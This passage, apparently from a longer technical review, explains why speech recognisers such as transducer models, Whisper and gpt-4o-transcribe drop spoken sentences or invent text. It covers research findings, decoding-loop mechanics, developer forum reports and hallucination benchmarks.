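In *Recognizing Long-Form Speech Using Streaming End-to-End Models* (2019), Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues trained a transducer on 56,000 hours of English voice searches, half of them shorter than 4.8 seconds. They tested it on more searches and on four kinds of speech absent from its training data: short telephone clips, uncut call-centre conversations, whole YouTube videos, and passages of at least 200 words from a novel, read by a synthetic voice.

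They then trained the same kind of model on more varied material: the searches plus 38,000 hours of speech recorded at a distance from the microphone, 4,000 hours of telephone speech and 190,000 hours of YouTube clips. The table gives WER and missing words as percentages.

| Test set | Median length | WER, trained on searches | Missing words | Missing words as a share of errors | WER, varied training | Missing words |
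|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice searches | 5.8 s | 4.9 | 1.0 | 20 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Short telephone clips | 3.7 s | 17.5 | 8.6 | 49 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Synthetic audiobook | 62.7 s | 49.0 | 43.6 | 89 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Call-centre conversations | 133.6 s | 58.0 | 52.2 | 90 | 34.7 | 26.5 |
| YouTube videos | 303.8 s | 69.1 | 65.4 | 95 | 12.0 | 3.1 |

Missing words make up a fifth of the search-trained model's errors on voice searches but about nine tenths of its errors on the three sets of long recordings. On the audiobook passages, it left out 43.6% of the words and transcribed only 4.9% incorrectly. Background noise can't explain these omissions, because the passages contain a single, clear synthetic voice.

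One likely cause is the way this network stores information about earlier audio. Its layers are LSTMs, which carry an internal state, a set of numbers that they update at every step. During training, the state resets to zero at the start of each clip. The encoder produces one vector every 60 milliseconds, so a typical search lasts about 80 steps and a typical YouTube video about 5,000. After the first few seconds of a video, the state can take values that never occurred in training.

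The researchers found that in these conditions the model preferred long sequences of blanks to words. Blanks are also by far the most common symbol in its training. A typical search contains about 80 blanks, one for each step, and only eight word pieces. That imbalance may be why the model produced blanks rather than random words, though the study did not test this.

### How an empty transcript wins

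In *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (2020), Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues looked for the part of the network responsible. Besides the encoder, a transducer has a prediction network, which reads the text so far, and a joint network, which combines the outputs of the encoder and the prediction network. They trained a complete voice-search model for 50,000 steps, then continued training only some of its parts and tested the resulting models on the synthetic audiobook.

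After 300,000 steps, the WER was 14.0% when only the prediction network had kept learning, 48.7% when only the encoder had, and 45.1% when the whole model had. The encoder was overfitting, or adapting to details of the training clips that other recordings do not share. Meanwhile, the WER on voice searches kept falling. A team that tested only voice searches would have had reason to continue training, and the resulting model would have dropped far more of the speech in long recordings.

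Another experiment used a model that processes the whole recording before it outputs any text. It was trained on YouTube clips no longer than 15.36 seconds. The researchers chose a video in which the model had omitted a great many words and cut excerpts from it, all starting at the beginning, with lengths from 10 to 29 seconds in one-second increments. The first few steps of every excerpt were identical and contained no speech, so the model should have given the blank a high probability there each time.

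After 50,000 training steps, the blank's probability was similar for all the excerpts. After 200,000 steps it varied widely, particularly for excerpts longer than 15 seconds. The openings were identical, so the difference must have come from the audio after them. This is a single video, but the instability began close to the length of the longest training clip, as one would expect from overfitting.

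Unreliable blanks cause sentences to be dropped during the beam search, which discards the weaker candidate texts as it goes. An empty text is usually among the candidates at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct text is 100 times as probable as the empty one, but that each further step multiplies the probability of the correct text by 0.90 and that of the empty text by 0.95. The empty text takes the lead after 86 steps, or about five seconds at 60 milliseconds a step. Once every correct candidate has dropped out of the beam, the search cannot recover the correct text, however clear the rest of the recording is.

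In an example from Chiu and colleagues, the early candidates are versions of "hey guys i don't know a", which match the audio. Later the empty text outscores them, and extensions of it, such as "subscribe", "please" and "hmm", fill the beam. Nobody in the recording says "subscribe", and the researchers suspect it appeared because it is so common in the YouTube training data. The same failure can therefore replace real speech with an invented word.

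The losses were also very uneven. A few recordings lost a large part of their text while many others lost little.

### Four remedies for transducers

Varied training data had the largest effect in the 2019 study. It cut the audiobook WER from 49.0% to 4.7% and the YouTube WER from 69.1% to 12.0%. The added clips averaged about four to six seconds, as short as the searches, so the model did not need five-minute examples to transcribe five-minute videos. But the mixture had both a wider range of clip lengths and more kinds of sound, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

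Even with varied training, the model still left out 26.5% of the words in call-centre conversations. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the sound of the calls and their much longer pauses caused these omissions.

The second remedy simulates long recordings. For about half of the training clips, the model starts with another clip's last token and final state, rather than a state of zeros. This has a similar effect to joining clips end to end but uses less memory. In the search-trained model, it reduced missing words in the audiobook from 43.6% to 6.9%. It helped much less with YouTube, where WER fell from 69.1% to 61.7%, because the videos also sound different from voice searches. Combined with varied training, it reduced missing words in the call-centre set from 26.5% to 17.1%.

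Chiu and colleagues added regularisation, meaning methods that make overfitting harder. They added random noise to the network's weights during training and used SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of the spectrogram so that the model cannot depend on any single detail. For the search-trained model, these methods and the simulated long recordings together lowered WER from 67.0% to 25.3% on YouTube videos and from 48.6% to 11.9% on the audiobook. WER on voice searches rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. Some overfitting remained, and some of the regularised models did better on long recordings at 50,000 steps than at the end of training.

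Overlapping inference changes the model's input but not the model. The program cuts a long recording into 16-second pieces that overlap by two seconds, transcribes each piece separately and merges the texts. It matches words in the overlap by their position in the audio. Where the two texts disagree, it keeps the word closer to the middle of its piece, because the model has less context for a word at the edge.

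This method greatly improved a model that had almost completely failed on long recordings. The researchers trained it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and its WER on the main LibriSpeech test set was 3.2%. On YouTube videos of two to ten minutes, its WER was 99.8%, and nearly all the errors were missing words. The table shows how overlapping pieces changed the errors, in per cent of the words spoken.

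| YouTube videos, model trained on LibriSpeech | Missing | Extra | Wrong | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording at once | 99.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Overlapping 16-second pieces | 3.6 | 7.2 | 22.2 | 33.0 |

The model now wrote something for most of the speech, but it got more than a fifth of the words wrong, mostly by choosing similar-sounding ones. It also added words far more often than before. On LibriSpeech itself, the overlapping pieces made no difference to WER.

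Overlapping inference did not help the streaming models, probably because they place words too inaccurately in time for the program to match them. It also did little for a model that already had strong regularisation. On the set with the longest YouTube videos, regularisation alone reduced WER from 22.3% to 14.8%; with overlapping inference added, it was 14.9%.

### Whisper's decoding loop

Whisper avoids the mismatch in length, because it trained on 30-second windows and always receives 30 seconds. But something has to decide where each window begins. In the program that OpenAI published with the model, that decision depends largely on what the model has just written. Each round works as follows:

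1. The program takes the next 30 seconds of audio from its current position, and fills up the window with silence if the recording is about to end.
2. The model estimates the probability that the window contains no speech. It then writes text, with timestamps that mark where each phrase starts and ends.
3. The program checks whether the text looks improbable or repetitive. If so, it asks the model to try again with more randomness.
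4. If the window appears to contain no speech, the program discards the text and moves 30 seconds ahead.
5. Otherwise it keeps the text, and moves either to the last timestamp or to the end of the window.

The model often also receives the text of the previous window, so that names and style stay consistent. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) point out in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* that the program leaves this text out when the decoding looks unreliable, because errors would otherwise spread from window to window.

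**A timestamp that is too late.** The eleven-sentence message from earlier lasts 45 seconds, or about 4.1 seconds per sentence. Suppose the sentence about the tablets is the seventh, and Whisper groups it with the eighth into a single phrase. The phrase begins at 24.6 seconds and runs past the end of the first window, so the model should write only the starting time. The table shows what happens if it writes 28.7 instead of 24.6.

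| Time in the recording | Spoken | Timestamp 24.6 s (correct) | Timestamp 28.7 s (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24.6 s | Sentences 1 to 6 | The first window transcribes them | The first window transcribes them |
| 24.6 to 28.7 s | "Please do not give him the new tablets before Friday." | The second window starts here | No window transcribes it |
| 28.7 to 45 s | Sentences 8 to 11 | The second window continues | The second window starts here |

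The lost sentence was in the first window's audio, but the model had left it for later, and the program then skipped it.

A smaller error can do more harm. If the timestamp is only 1.2 seconds late, the second window begins after "Please do not", and the transcript reads "Give him the new tablets before Friday."

**The model can write its end-of-text token too early, even when its timestamps are correct.** When the model closes a phrase with a timestamp and then writes this token, the program assumes the rest of the window contains no speech and moves ahead the full 30 seconds. If the model stops after the sixth sentence, the next window begins at 30 seconds, so the transcript loses the sentence about the tablets and the start of the one after it. If the model stops after the first sentence, the transcript loses nearly 26 seconds of audio.

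A pause could plausibly make the model stop early, since a finished sentence followed by silence resembles the end of many training transcripts. An attacker can also compute a sound that makes the model write the end-of-transcript token immediately.

The program's checks are poor at catching an early stop. One of them averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and rejects the text if the average is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token. Suppose the model writes 60 tokens with a probability of 90% each, then the end-of-text token with a probability of only 30%. The average is

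(60 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.3) / 61 = −0.12

which is far above the limit. A single doubtful decision to stop barely affects an average over dozens of confident words. The other check measures how well the text compresses, because highly compressible text usually means a repetition loop. Neither check compares the amount of text with the amount of speech.

**The no-speech rule.** Radford and colleagues found that the probability of the no-speech token alone did not separate speech from silence well enough, so the program skips a window only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the text is below −1.

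The second condition protects quiet or unusual voices less than clear speech, because the model is less certain of their words. If a patient whispers "no" in an otherwise silent half-minute, the model may transcribe the word correctly but give it a probability of 30%, and put the chance of no speech at 70%. The program then discards the answer and anything else in the window, since it always moves ahead by the full 30 seconds. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between lost speech and invented text.

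The temperature setting controls randomness. On the first attempt it is 0, and the decoder uses the most probable tokens. If the text fails either check, the program retries, raising the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0, and the decoder draws each token at random according to adjusted probabilities. A retry can recover words that the first attempt missed, but it can also stop at a different point or write a different timestamp. The program keeps the last attempt even if it also fails the checks.

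Whisper sometimes ignored the first few words of a window of audio, so Radford and colleagues required the first timestamp to fall within the first second. They describe many of the remaining errors in long recordings as "decidedly non-human", including "not transcribing the first or last few words of an audio segment". They attribute these errors to a mixture of weaknesses in the decoder, the language modelling and the matching of text to audio, and suggest further training on high-quality transcripts as a possible remedy.

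They did not report how often each step of the loop loses a sentence. It is also unclear why self-hosted Whisper missed whispered words in EARS. The client had already cut that audio into pieces shorter than 30 seconds, so a wrong starting point for the next window is an unlikely cause. An early end-of-text token and a no-speech rule on the server are both still possible.

### What developers reported about gpt-4o-transcribe

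OpenAI released gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech recogniser based on its GPT-4o language model, in March 2025. Developers on OpenAI's forum soon reported missing text. Many had compared the new model with OpenAI's hosted whisper-1, which returned the complete transcript.

Several reports describe transcripts that are missing the end of the recording. In *gpt-4o-transcribe drops the end of recordings*, a developer compares three models' transcripts of the same short clip. The smaller gpt-4o-mini-transcribe and a Deepgram model both produced "Testing pineapples and cats, as well as cheetahs, which are cats", with slightly different punctuation. The larger gpt-4o-transcribe stopped after "cheetahs". It is very unlikely that the other two models both invented the same three words, so the recording must have contained them. The developer estimated that the ending was dropped in about one of every eight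 recordings, and added that the sound quality was poor.

A German-speaking user in *Gpt-4o-transcribe truncates the transcript* often lost the last sentence of a dictation, and found that waiting two or three seconds before stopping the recording helped. Another developer cut recordings into 45-second pieces and lost text mostly from the end of a piece, but sometimes from the beginning. A third lost sentences from the middle as well.

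Developers have repeatedly reported missing speech in recordings with pauses. The opening post of *GPT-4o Transcribe Inconsistent with Paused Audio* describes a recording in which someone says "Best places to visit in london", pauses, and says "Best places to visit in uk". On some runs the transcript contained only the London question, and on others only the UK one. Whisper transcribed both every time. Another developer's transcript of a 17-minute phone call skipped several minutes from around the eighth minute and seemed to repeat an earlier passage. The developer noticed that this tended to happen when both callers fell silent or mumbled.

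Transcripts of longer recordings often stopped after a certain time. *Gpt-4o-transcribe truncates output after ~8-9 minutes even on short segments* describes text that stopped after eight or nine minutes with no error message, even after the developer tried different file formats, volumes and lengths. Other users reported cut-offs at just under 10 minutes, between 10 and 11, or a little over 13.

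An output length limit probably explains most of these longer cases. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe*, the model's documentation page, lists a maximum of 2,000 output tokens. After another user suggested this explanation, a developer in the thread checked the response and found that it had used 2,048 output tokens. Three English words are roughly four tokens, so 2,048 tokens are about 1,500 words. A fast speaker at 180 words a minute would reach the limit after eight and a half minutes. At the pace of the example message, it would take more than ten minutes, and a slow conversation could last for 13.

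The token limit cannot explain the text missing from short clips. A sentence about cheetahs uses a few dozen tokens at most, and 45 seconds of speech uses about 150. If the model produces an end-of-text token too early, that could explain the lost endings and the transcripts that stop at a pause, but not why the London question sometimes disappeared while the later one survived. OpenAI could also be processing the audio before the model receives it. OpenAI has not published a cause.

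These individual reports do not establish a failure rate. People who receive complete transcripts have little reason to post, and nobody in the threads tested a fixed set of recordings. The estimate of one in eight comes from a single person's recordings.

### Fixes that worked for some users

A participant in *Persistent Truncation Issues with GPT-4o-Transcribe* was losing large parts of conversations until they added a prompt that told the model not to omit, summarise or clean up anything. They had also changed the temperature to 0.2 and could not rule out that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Another participant tried the same prompt on long files made by joining several synthetic-speech recordings, and still lost a final sentence or even a paragraph or two. Single recordings of the same size were transcribed in full.

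Cochran and colleagues ran four sides of old interview cassettes through gpt-4o-transcribe five times with each of three prompt settings. WER for the same audio ranged from 15.7% to 28.0% on one side without a prompt, and from 36.6% to 77.2% on another with general formatting instructions. The output limit is unlikely to be the reason, because their software usually split ten minutes of tape into about six pieces. These differences don't measure lost sentences, but they suggest caution about any fix tried only a few times, and they make one good transcript weak evidence that a new prompt has solved the problem.

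The same study transcribed 19 cassette sides with and without a prompt containing names, a short biography and local vocabulary. The prompt did not detectably change WER. The researchers did not test an instruction to leave nothing out.

The other common suggestion was `chunking_strategy`, a setting that lets OpenAI's server divide the recording before transcription. In October 2025, a developer reported in *GPT-4o-transcribe truncation issue after the diarize API update* that the model had begun, after an update, to drop the end of a recording if the speaker paused. Automatic chunking restored the endings, but the model now invented text for pieces that contained only background noise, and its accuracy seemed slightly worse. The developer tried to keep the recording in one piece by requiring ten seconds of silence before a cut, but the service did not seem to apply that setting properly.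 This is one person's experience, but the mechanism is plausible. Smaller pieces give the model fewer chances to stop before later speech, and some contain no speech.

### What is known about its successor

OpenAI introduced GPT Transcribe for recorded files and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio in July 2026. According to its transcription guide as of late November 2026, OpenAI will shut down gpt-4o-transcribe and whisper-1 on 26 February 2027 and recommends GPT Transcribe for recordings. Anyone who went back to whisper-1 because its transcripts were complete will have to switch models again.

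OpenAI has not said whether the new model fixes the missing text. Its launch announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, promises better accuracy on short phrases, numbers and noisy speech, but doesn't mention lost endings. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) lists completeness of the final transcript among the things developers should check for themselves. The new model's documentation page, OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*, does not list an output limit like the old model's. OpenAI may have removed the limit or left it off the page.

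The published scores do not settle the question either. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports that GPT Transcribe had a word error rate (WER) of 3.31% in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 0.7 points lower than gpt-4o-transcribe. But if one recording in a hundred lost a final sentence with a tenth of its words, the average WER would rise by only 0.1 points.

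There appears to be no public test of whether GPT Transcribe drops endings, loses speech around pauses or stops transcribing after several minutes. The nearest evidence is for its live counterpart, GPT-Live-Transcribe. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, it left out 1.2% of the words in quiet English and 0.5% with a fan running, among the lowest figures for the systems they tested. The messages averaged about 100 words, far too short to reveal a cut-off after eight minutes, and the team did not test GPT Transcribe itself.

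## Sentences invented or repeated

A decoder loses speech when it stops too early and adds unspoken words when it fails to stop. It can fail to stop on a few seconds of ordinary conversation.

In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder-decoder model on the LibriSpeech audiobooks. Its WER on the main LibriSpeech test set was 4.7%. They then ran it on 39,323 clips from the British National Corpus, a collection of everyday conversations that British speakers taped on portable recorders in the early 1990s. Each clip had 5 to 15 words and lasted at most 15 seconds, so a correct transcript would seldom exceed 100 characters.

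The model wrote at least 200 characters for 170 of the clips (0.4%), and more than 500 for some five-second clips. The long transcripts repeated the same words or phrases over and over. In one clip, the speaker said "representation what it is anyway proposal representation", and the model wrote "fishin", then "hm" twice, then a long string of "hu".

The team also tested an older kind of recogniser, trained on the same audiobooks, that works through the sound frame by frame. None of its transcripts reached 200 characters. It transcribed the same clip as "ay ay sir r e l m proposal revision", which is nearly as wrong but has a plausible length. Its WER on LibriSpeech was slightly higher, at 5.5%, so the model that produced the runaway text would have looked better in an audiobook test.

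The difference probably lies in the attention mechanism. On a normal audiobook clip, the attention weights moved steadily from beginning to end. On the problem clip, they kept returning to one stretch near the end, and nothing in the decoder's design forces them to move on. A stronger encoder-decoder model from another group, with a LibriSpeech WER of 2.7%, produced 95 runaway transcripts, while a model with attention in its encoder but no text-generating decoder produced 34.

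The method of scoring candidate texts also contributed. Each extra token lowers a text's total probability, so a plain beam search favours short transcripts. Graves had to correct this bias in the first transducer, and Keung and colleagues corrected it by dividing the logarithm of the probability by ((5 + n) / 6)^α, where n is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. This division favours transcripts that loop, because each further repeat is easy to predict and so lowers the total probability only a little.

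Suppose the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 60%, and could then repeat the last one 90 times at 97% each. With the full correction (α = 1), the text with the repeats scores higher, at −0.45 compared with −2.04 for the ten tokens alone. Without the correction (α = 0), the ten tokens alone score higher, at −5.11 compared with −7.85.

Switching the correction off left only 11 of the 170 runaway transcripts, but the WER on audiobooks rose from 4.7% to 6.7%. The team got better results by using a second network to predict how long each transcript should be and cutting off anything beyond 1.3 times that length. This left 10 of the 170 and did not raise the audiobook WER. It didn't lower the WER on the conversations either, because the words the loops had replaced were still missing.

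### Why weak evidence produces fluent text

These audiobook models did not produce garbled text when given digital silence or white noise. But Whisper produces text during silence, probably because of a combination of its design and its training captions.

Whisper's decoder is a language model conditioned on sound. Bayes' rule separates the two influences on the next token. If y is a possible next token, h the text so far and a the audio, then

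Pr(y | h, a) ∝ Pr(y | h) × Pr(a | h, y)

The first factor is how likely y is to follow h in the training transcripts, regardless of the audio. The second is how well the audio fits if y comes next. The network doesn't compute the two factors separately, but training pushes its output towards their product. When the audio fits every continuation about equally well, the second factor cancels out. The choice then depends only on which words tend to follow h in the transcripts, so the result reads like a normal sentence.

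Silence should be different, because it is strong evidence that there is nothing to transcribe. A model can learn this only if its training transcripts are empty where the audio contains no speech. OpenAI collected Whisper's transcripts from the internet, cut the recordings into 30-second windows and paired each window with the text that fell inside it. When Radford and colleagues inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors, they found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. They removed the worst sources, but checking source by source can't catch every window with a faulty transcript.

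They also trained on only a sample of the windows without speech, which can make a false caption more likely than no caption. Suppose the collection has 1,000 windows of closing music, of which 900 have no caption and 100 have the caption "Thanks for watching", either because the words appear on screen or because the caption is a few seconds late. A model that learned those proportions would write nothing. But if training keeps only one in ten of the windows without a caption, 90 remain against 100 with the phrase, so the phrase becomes the more likely output. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has published neither the training recordings nor the share of speechless windows it kept.

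Once the decoder has written the first word of a stock phrase, the rest follows easily. Suppose it gives "Thanks" a probability of only 20%, and then gives "for", "watching", the exclamation mark and the end-of-text token 90% each. The average log probability is

(ln 0.2 + 4 × ln 0.9) / 5 = −0.41

Whisper's no-speech rule discards text only if this average is below −1, so Whisper keeps the phrase even when it puts the probability of no speech at 99%. Meanwhile, a correct transcript of whispered speech can fall below −1 if the model is uncertain about it.

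### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of Whisper on audio without speech. The team assembled 301,317 clips, most of them from AudioSet, a large collection of sounds from YouTube. They used the collections' labels to remove anything that might contain human voices, and left out music because its labels were unreliable. They added white noise, pink noise and silence of many lengths.

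Whisper large-v3 produced transcripts containing letters or numbers for 121,378 clips, or 40.3%. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Of the 41,231 different texts, 1,270 appeared more than once, and these made up two thirds of the transcripts.

Several of the phrases seem to come from video captions. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" is a credit that volunteers add to subtitles. Hardly anyone would say it aloud, so the model must have learned it from text that had no matching speech.

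The sound has some influence on the wording. Whisper wrote "meow" 0.48% of the time, and animal sounds were the most likely to set off loops. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples of wording related to the sound, such as "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog and "the train is coming up" for a car horn, and of unrelated wording, such as "thank you" for a jackhammer and "you" for a frying pan.

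The length of a clip can matter as much as the sound. Barański and colleagues cropped or joined 200 sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. At any given length, fewer than a third of the invented texts matched the text for the original file, so the sound alone did not determine the words. Ten seconds is not a safe length in general, because in a separate test on 8,272 AudioSet clips of that length, the rate was between 31% and 49% for every category of sound.

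### A benchmark with eight kinds of audio

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) built a benchmark that also contains speech, so a model cannot do well by writing nothing. The benchmark has 11,852 clips in eight parts.

| Part | Clips | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone, the faint noise of an empty room, at six levels and seven lengths | 42 | Nothing |
| Music | 600 | Nothing |
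| Other sounds, with labels that rule out voices | 1,168 | Nothing |
| A unit of speech repeated an exact number of times | 1,440 | That number of repeats |
| Speech mixed with noise at five levels | 1,200 | The transcript |
| Everyday Malaysian speech | 4,694 | The transcript |
| One phrase spoken alone | 88 | The phrase |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2,620 | The transcript |

The repetition part penalises errors in both directions, because a model can write too many repeats or delete the repeated speech.

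Zolkepli added another 6,267 clips to check whether a model can still transcribe the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. A model should write "Thank you for watching" when somebody says it but not when it hears only music, and the benchmark contains both cases. Four public lists, two of them from the Krakow group, supplied 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages. Speech synthesisers read aloud the phrases that the lists recorded at least twice, except in a few languages where the recogniser used for checking was too inaccurate. Each spoken phrase appears three times, once alone, once with two seconds of digital silence on either side, and once with two seconds of room tone on either side. Another set, with 20 clips in each of 58 languages, checks whether a model is also accurate in languages other than English.

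The table shows the percentage of clips without speech for which each of three OpenAI models produced text. Turbo is a faster version of large-v3 with four decoder layers instead of 32.

| Audio | What counts | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | Words | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Music | Words | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Other sounds | Words | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 |
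| All three | Any output, even a full stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figure for other sounds is the most reliable. The room tone result comes from only 42 clips, so a single clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing, so a few of the words could be real lyrics. Zolkepli also tested two Malay versions of Whisper whose training included audio without speech. They produced far less text over noise but dropped more real speech.

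### Why the published rates disagree

Published rates of invented text for large-v3 alone range from about 21% to 100%. The table lists them, including the earlier results from the developers of Universal-1.

| Source | Test audio | What counts | Rate for large-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-1's developers | Two sets of 200 ambient sounds | Any text | 99.5 and 100 |
| Universal-1's developers | The same clips | Ten characters or more | 35 and 39.5 |
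| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips without voices or music | Letters or numbers | 40.3 |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 sounds from FSD50K | Words | 89.9 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 urban sounds | Text that passes a no-speech filter | 76.1 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 environmental sounds | Text that passes a no-speech filter | 44.3 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 sounds from FSD50K | Text that passes a no-speech filter | 21.4 |

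The Universal-1 rows show how much the rate falls when inventions below a minimum length are not counted. This also leaves out an invented "no" or "okay", which can matter in a medical record or an interview.

The audio matters just as much. The last three rows use the same model, filter and definition, yet the highest rate is more than three times the lowest. The lowest rate, 21.35%, needs some caution because the paper gives exactly the same figure for Whisper's small model on that collection, which could be a copying error.

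Decoding settings are a third source of disagreement. Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English and otherwise mostly kept its default settings, which normally include the no-speech rule. Zolkepli used automatic language detection and disabled retries of suspicious text at a higher temperature. Zolkepli argues that this is closer to how many products work, because vLLM, a program companies use to run models on servers, offers none of Whisper's usual thresholds.

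The no-speech threshold strongly affects how much invented text remains. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied this threshold for Whisper's medium model, discarding a transcript whenever its no-speech probability exceeded it. At a threshold of 0.4, text remained for an average of 13.1% of the clips without speech, compared with 42.8% at 0.7. But the lower threshold also wrongly discarded 0.8% of LibriSpeech clips, compared with 0.09% at the higher one. LibriSpeech is clear, read speech, so more clips of quiet or hesitant speakers would probably be discarded.

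Ordinary speech collections can make the problem look negligible. Zolkepli searched about 8,000 clips from each of seven collections for two signs of failure: a run of six or more identical tokens, or words transcribed where the Silero voice activity detector found no speech. In AudioSet, whose clips are not cut to fit the speech, 54.7% of clips showed a failure. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, as well as podcasts, but its clips begin and end with the speech, and only 0.41% showed a failure. A set of clean read speech had one failure in 8,000 clips.

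That search also produced 4,421 real recordings in which Silero detected no speech. All three OpenAI models wrote words on nearly every one, which is less striking given that most of the clips were selected partly because large-v3 had failed on them. Some of the "invented" words may also come from faint real speech, since Silero rejected most of the whispered audio in the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues.

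### How a phrase becomes a loop

The decoder predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. If it has written "thank you" three times, a fourth is likely, and each repetition makes another more likely. Clear speech normally breaks the loop because the audio favours different words. Noise provides little evidence for different words, so with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the loop can continue until it reaches the output limit.

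Real speech at the start gives the decoder something to repeat. Barański and colleagues took 80 short clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. When the sound did not overlap the speech, they detected loops or known stock phrases in 0.3% of files with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. The rate rose most once files were too long for one 30-second window.

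Loops occurred in 80% of the detected cases when the padding contained added sounds, but in only 34% when it was pure silence, where stock phrases were more common. The team could detect only loops and phrases on its list, so it would have missed any other invented sentence. Zolkepli cites a study of people with aphasia in which Whisper also invented more text for speakers with longer pauses.

Radford and colleagues use a beam search with five candidates, partly to reduce loops. In the Krakow test, where the sound did not overlap the speech, going from one candidate to five raised the share of files with detected inventions from 19.5% to 28.2%. The reported percentages imply that loops affected about 15% of files in both cases, while the share with stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. A wider search is better at finding probable text, and without speech the most probable text may be a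 stock phrase.

Looping also varies greatly between models. In the repetition part of Zolkepli's benchmark, at least 95% of large-v3's transcripts had no more repeats than the speaker said. Turbo wrote about 18 times too many, or more, in its worst 5% of clips. On read speech in 58 languages, turbo looped on 4.7% of clips and large-v3 on 0.9%. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the real recordings on which large-v3 had looped, so a collection of one model's worst failures is a poor test of another.

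A few loops can account for much of a model's WER. One of the Malay models had a WER of 60.7% on everyday Malaysian speech, which fell to 33.9% after Zolkepli removed the roughly 1% of clips that contained a run of six or more identical tokens.

### How earlier text carries a loop forward

A loop in one window need not end there, because the next window often receives its text as context, an arrangement known as conditioning on previous text. In a conversation with long silences, a loop can spread as follows:

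1. The speaker finishes, and the next window contains almost no speech. The decoder writes a short phrase such as "Yes, that's right."
2. The program accepts the phrase and passes it to the following window as context.
3. That window is silent too. The phrase in the context is now the best available clue to what comes next, so the decoder writes it again, perhaps several times.
4. When speech returns, the context is full of repeats. The decoder may continue them and leave out the new words.

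The program's safeguards are unlikely to stop the early steps. The compression check rejects only text that shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, and a short sentence written twice shrinks by a factor of about two at most, so it usually passes. It then usually reaches the next window, because the program withholds text only if the temperature was 0.5 or higher.

When Radford and colleagues added the earlier text to their decoding method, the average WER on seven sets of long recordings fell from 10.2% to 10.0%. WER fell from 19.4% to 18.1% on interviews with African American speakers but rose from 4.6% to 6.2% on excerpts from a television show.

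The harm is much larger in recordings with more silence. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) recorded 27 German survey interviews in virtual reality. The interviewer and the interviewee each wore a headset with its own microphone, so each of the 54 recordings has long silences while the other person speaks. The table gives the results as percentages of the words spoken, except for the last column, which gives the number per hour of audio of inserted passages at least five words long.

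| System | Audio and context | WER | Missing | Extra | Passages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Whole recording, earlier text as context | 44.5 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 24.5 |
| WhisperX with large-v3 | Speech segments from a VAD | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Whisper turbo | Whole recording, earlier text as context | 30.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Whisper turbo | Whole recording, no earlier text | 12.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
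| CrisperWhisper 2 | Whole recording | 22.2 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| CrisperWhisper 2 | Speech segments from a VAD | 12.8 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The first two rows use the same model, but one has 24.5 inserted passages an hour and the other has one. WhisperX removes the silences, chooses different places to cut, and transcribes the segments in batches, without the text of earlier segments as context. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes matters most.

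The two turbo rows are more informative because they differ only in context. Without the earlier text, WER falls from 30.1% to 12.8%, even though the audio contains the same silences. Conditioning on previous text therefore causes more than half of turbo's errors in these interviews. It is probably a major cause for large-v3 too, but Schrottenbacher and colleagues did not test that model with the context switched off. Turbo still inserted 3.6 passages an hour without the earlier text, so the silences also cause some invention within single windows.

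Large-v3 left out fewer words in WhisperX, as well as adding fewer. It omitted 4.0% of the words, compared with 13.0% with default decoding. This fits the last step of the sequence above, in which a loop replaces real speech. Every system still missed short answers.

Some of the inserted words might have been real speech that the microphones picked up from the other person. The team checked and found that only 1% to 5% of the inserted words matched what the other person was saying.

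A count of inserted passages can understate how much text a model adds. On whole recordings, CrisperWhisper 2, a recogniser designed to write down every word and filler, inserted only 3.4 passages an hour but added 9.7% extra words. Eleven of its insertions were 50 words or longer, and one repeated the German phrase "ja das ist ja" for 886 words. That loop counts as one passage but makes up roughly a sixth of the extra words.

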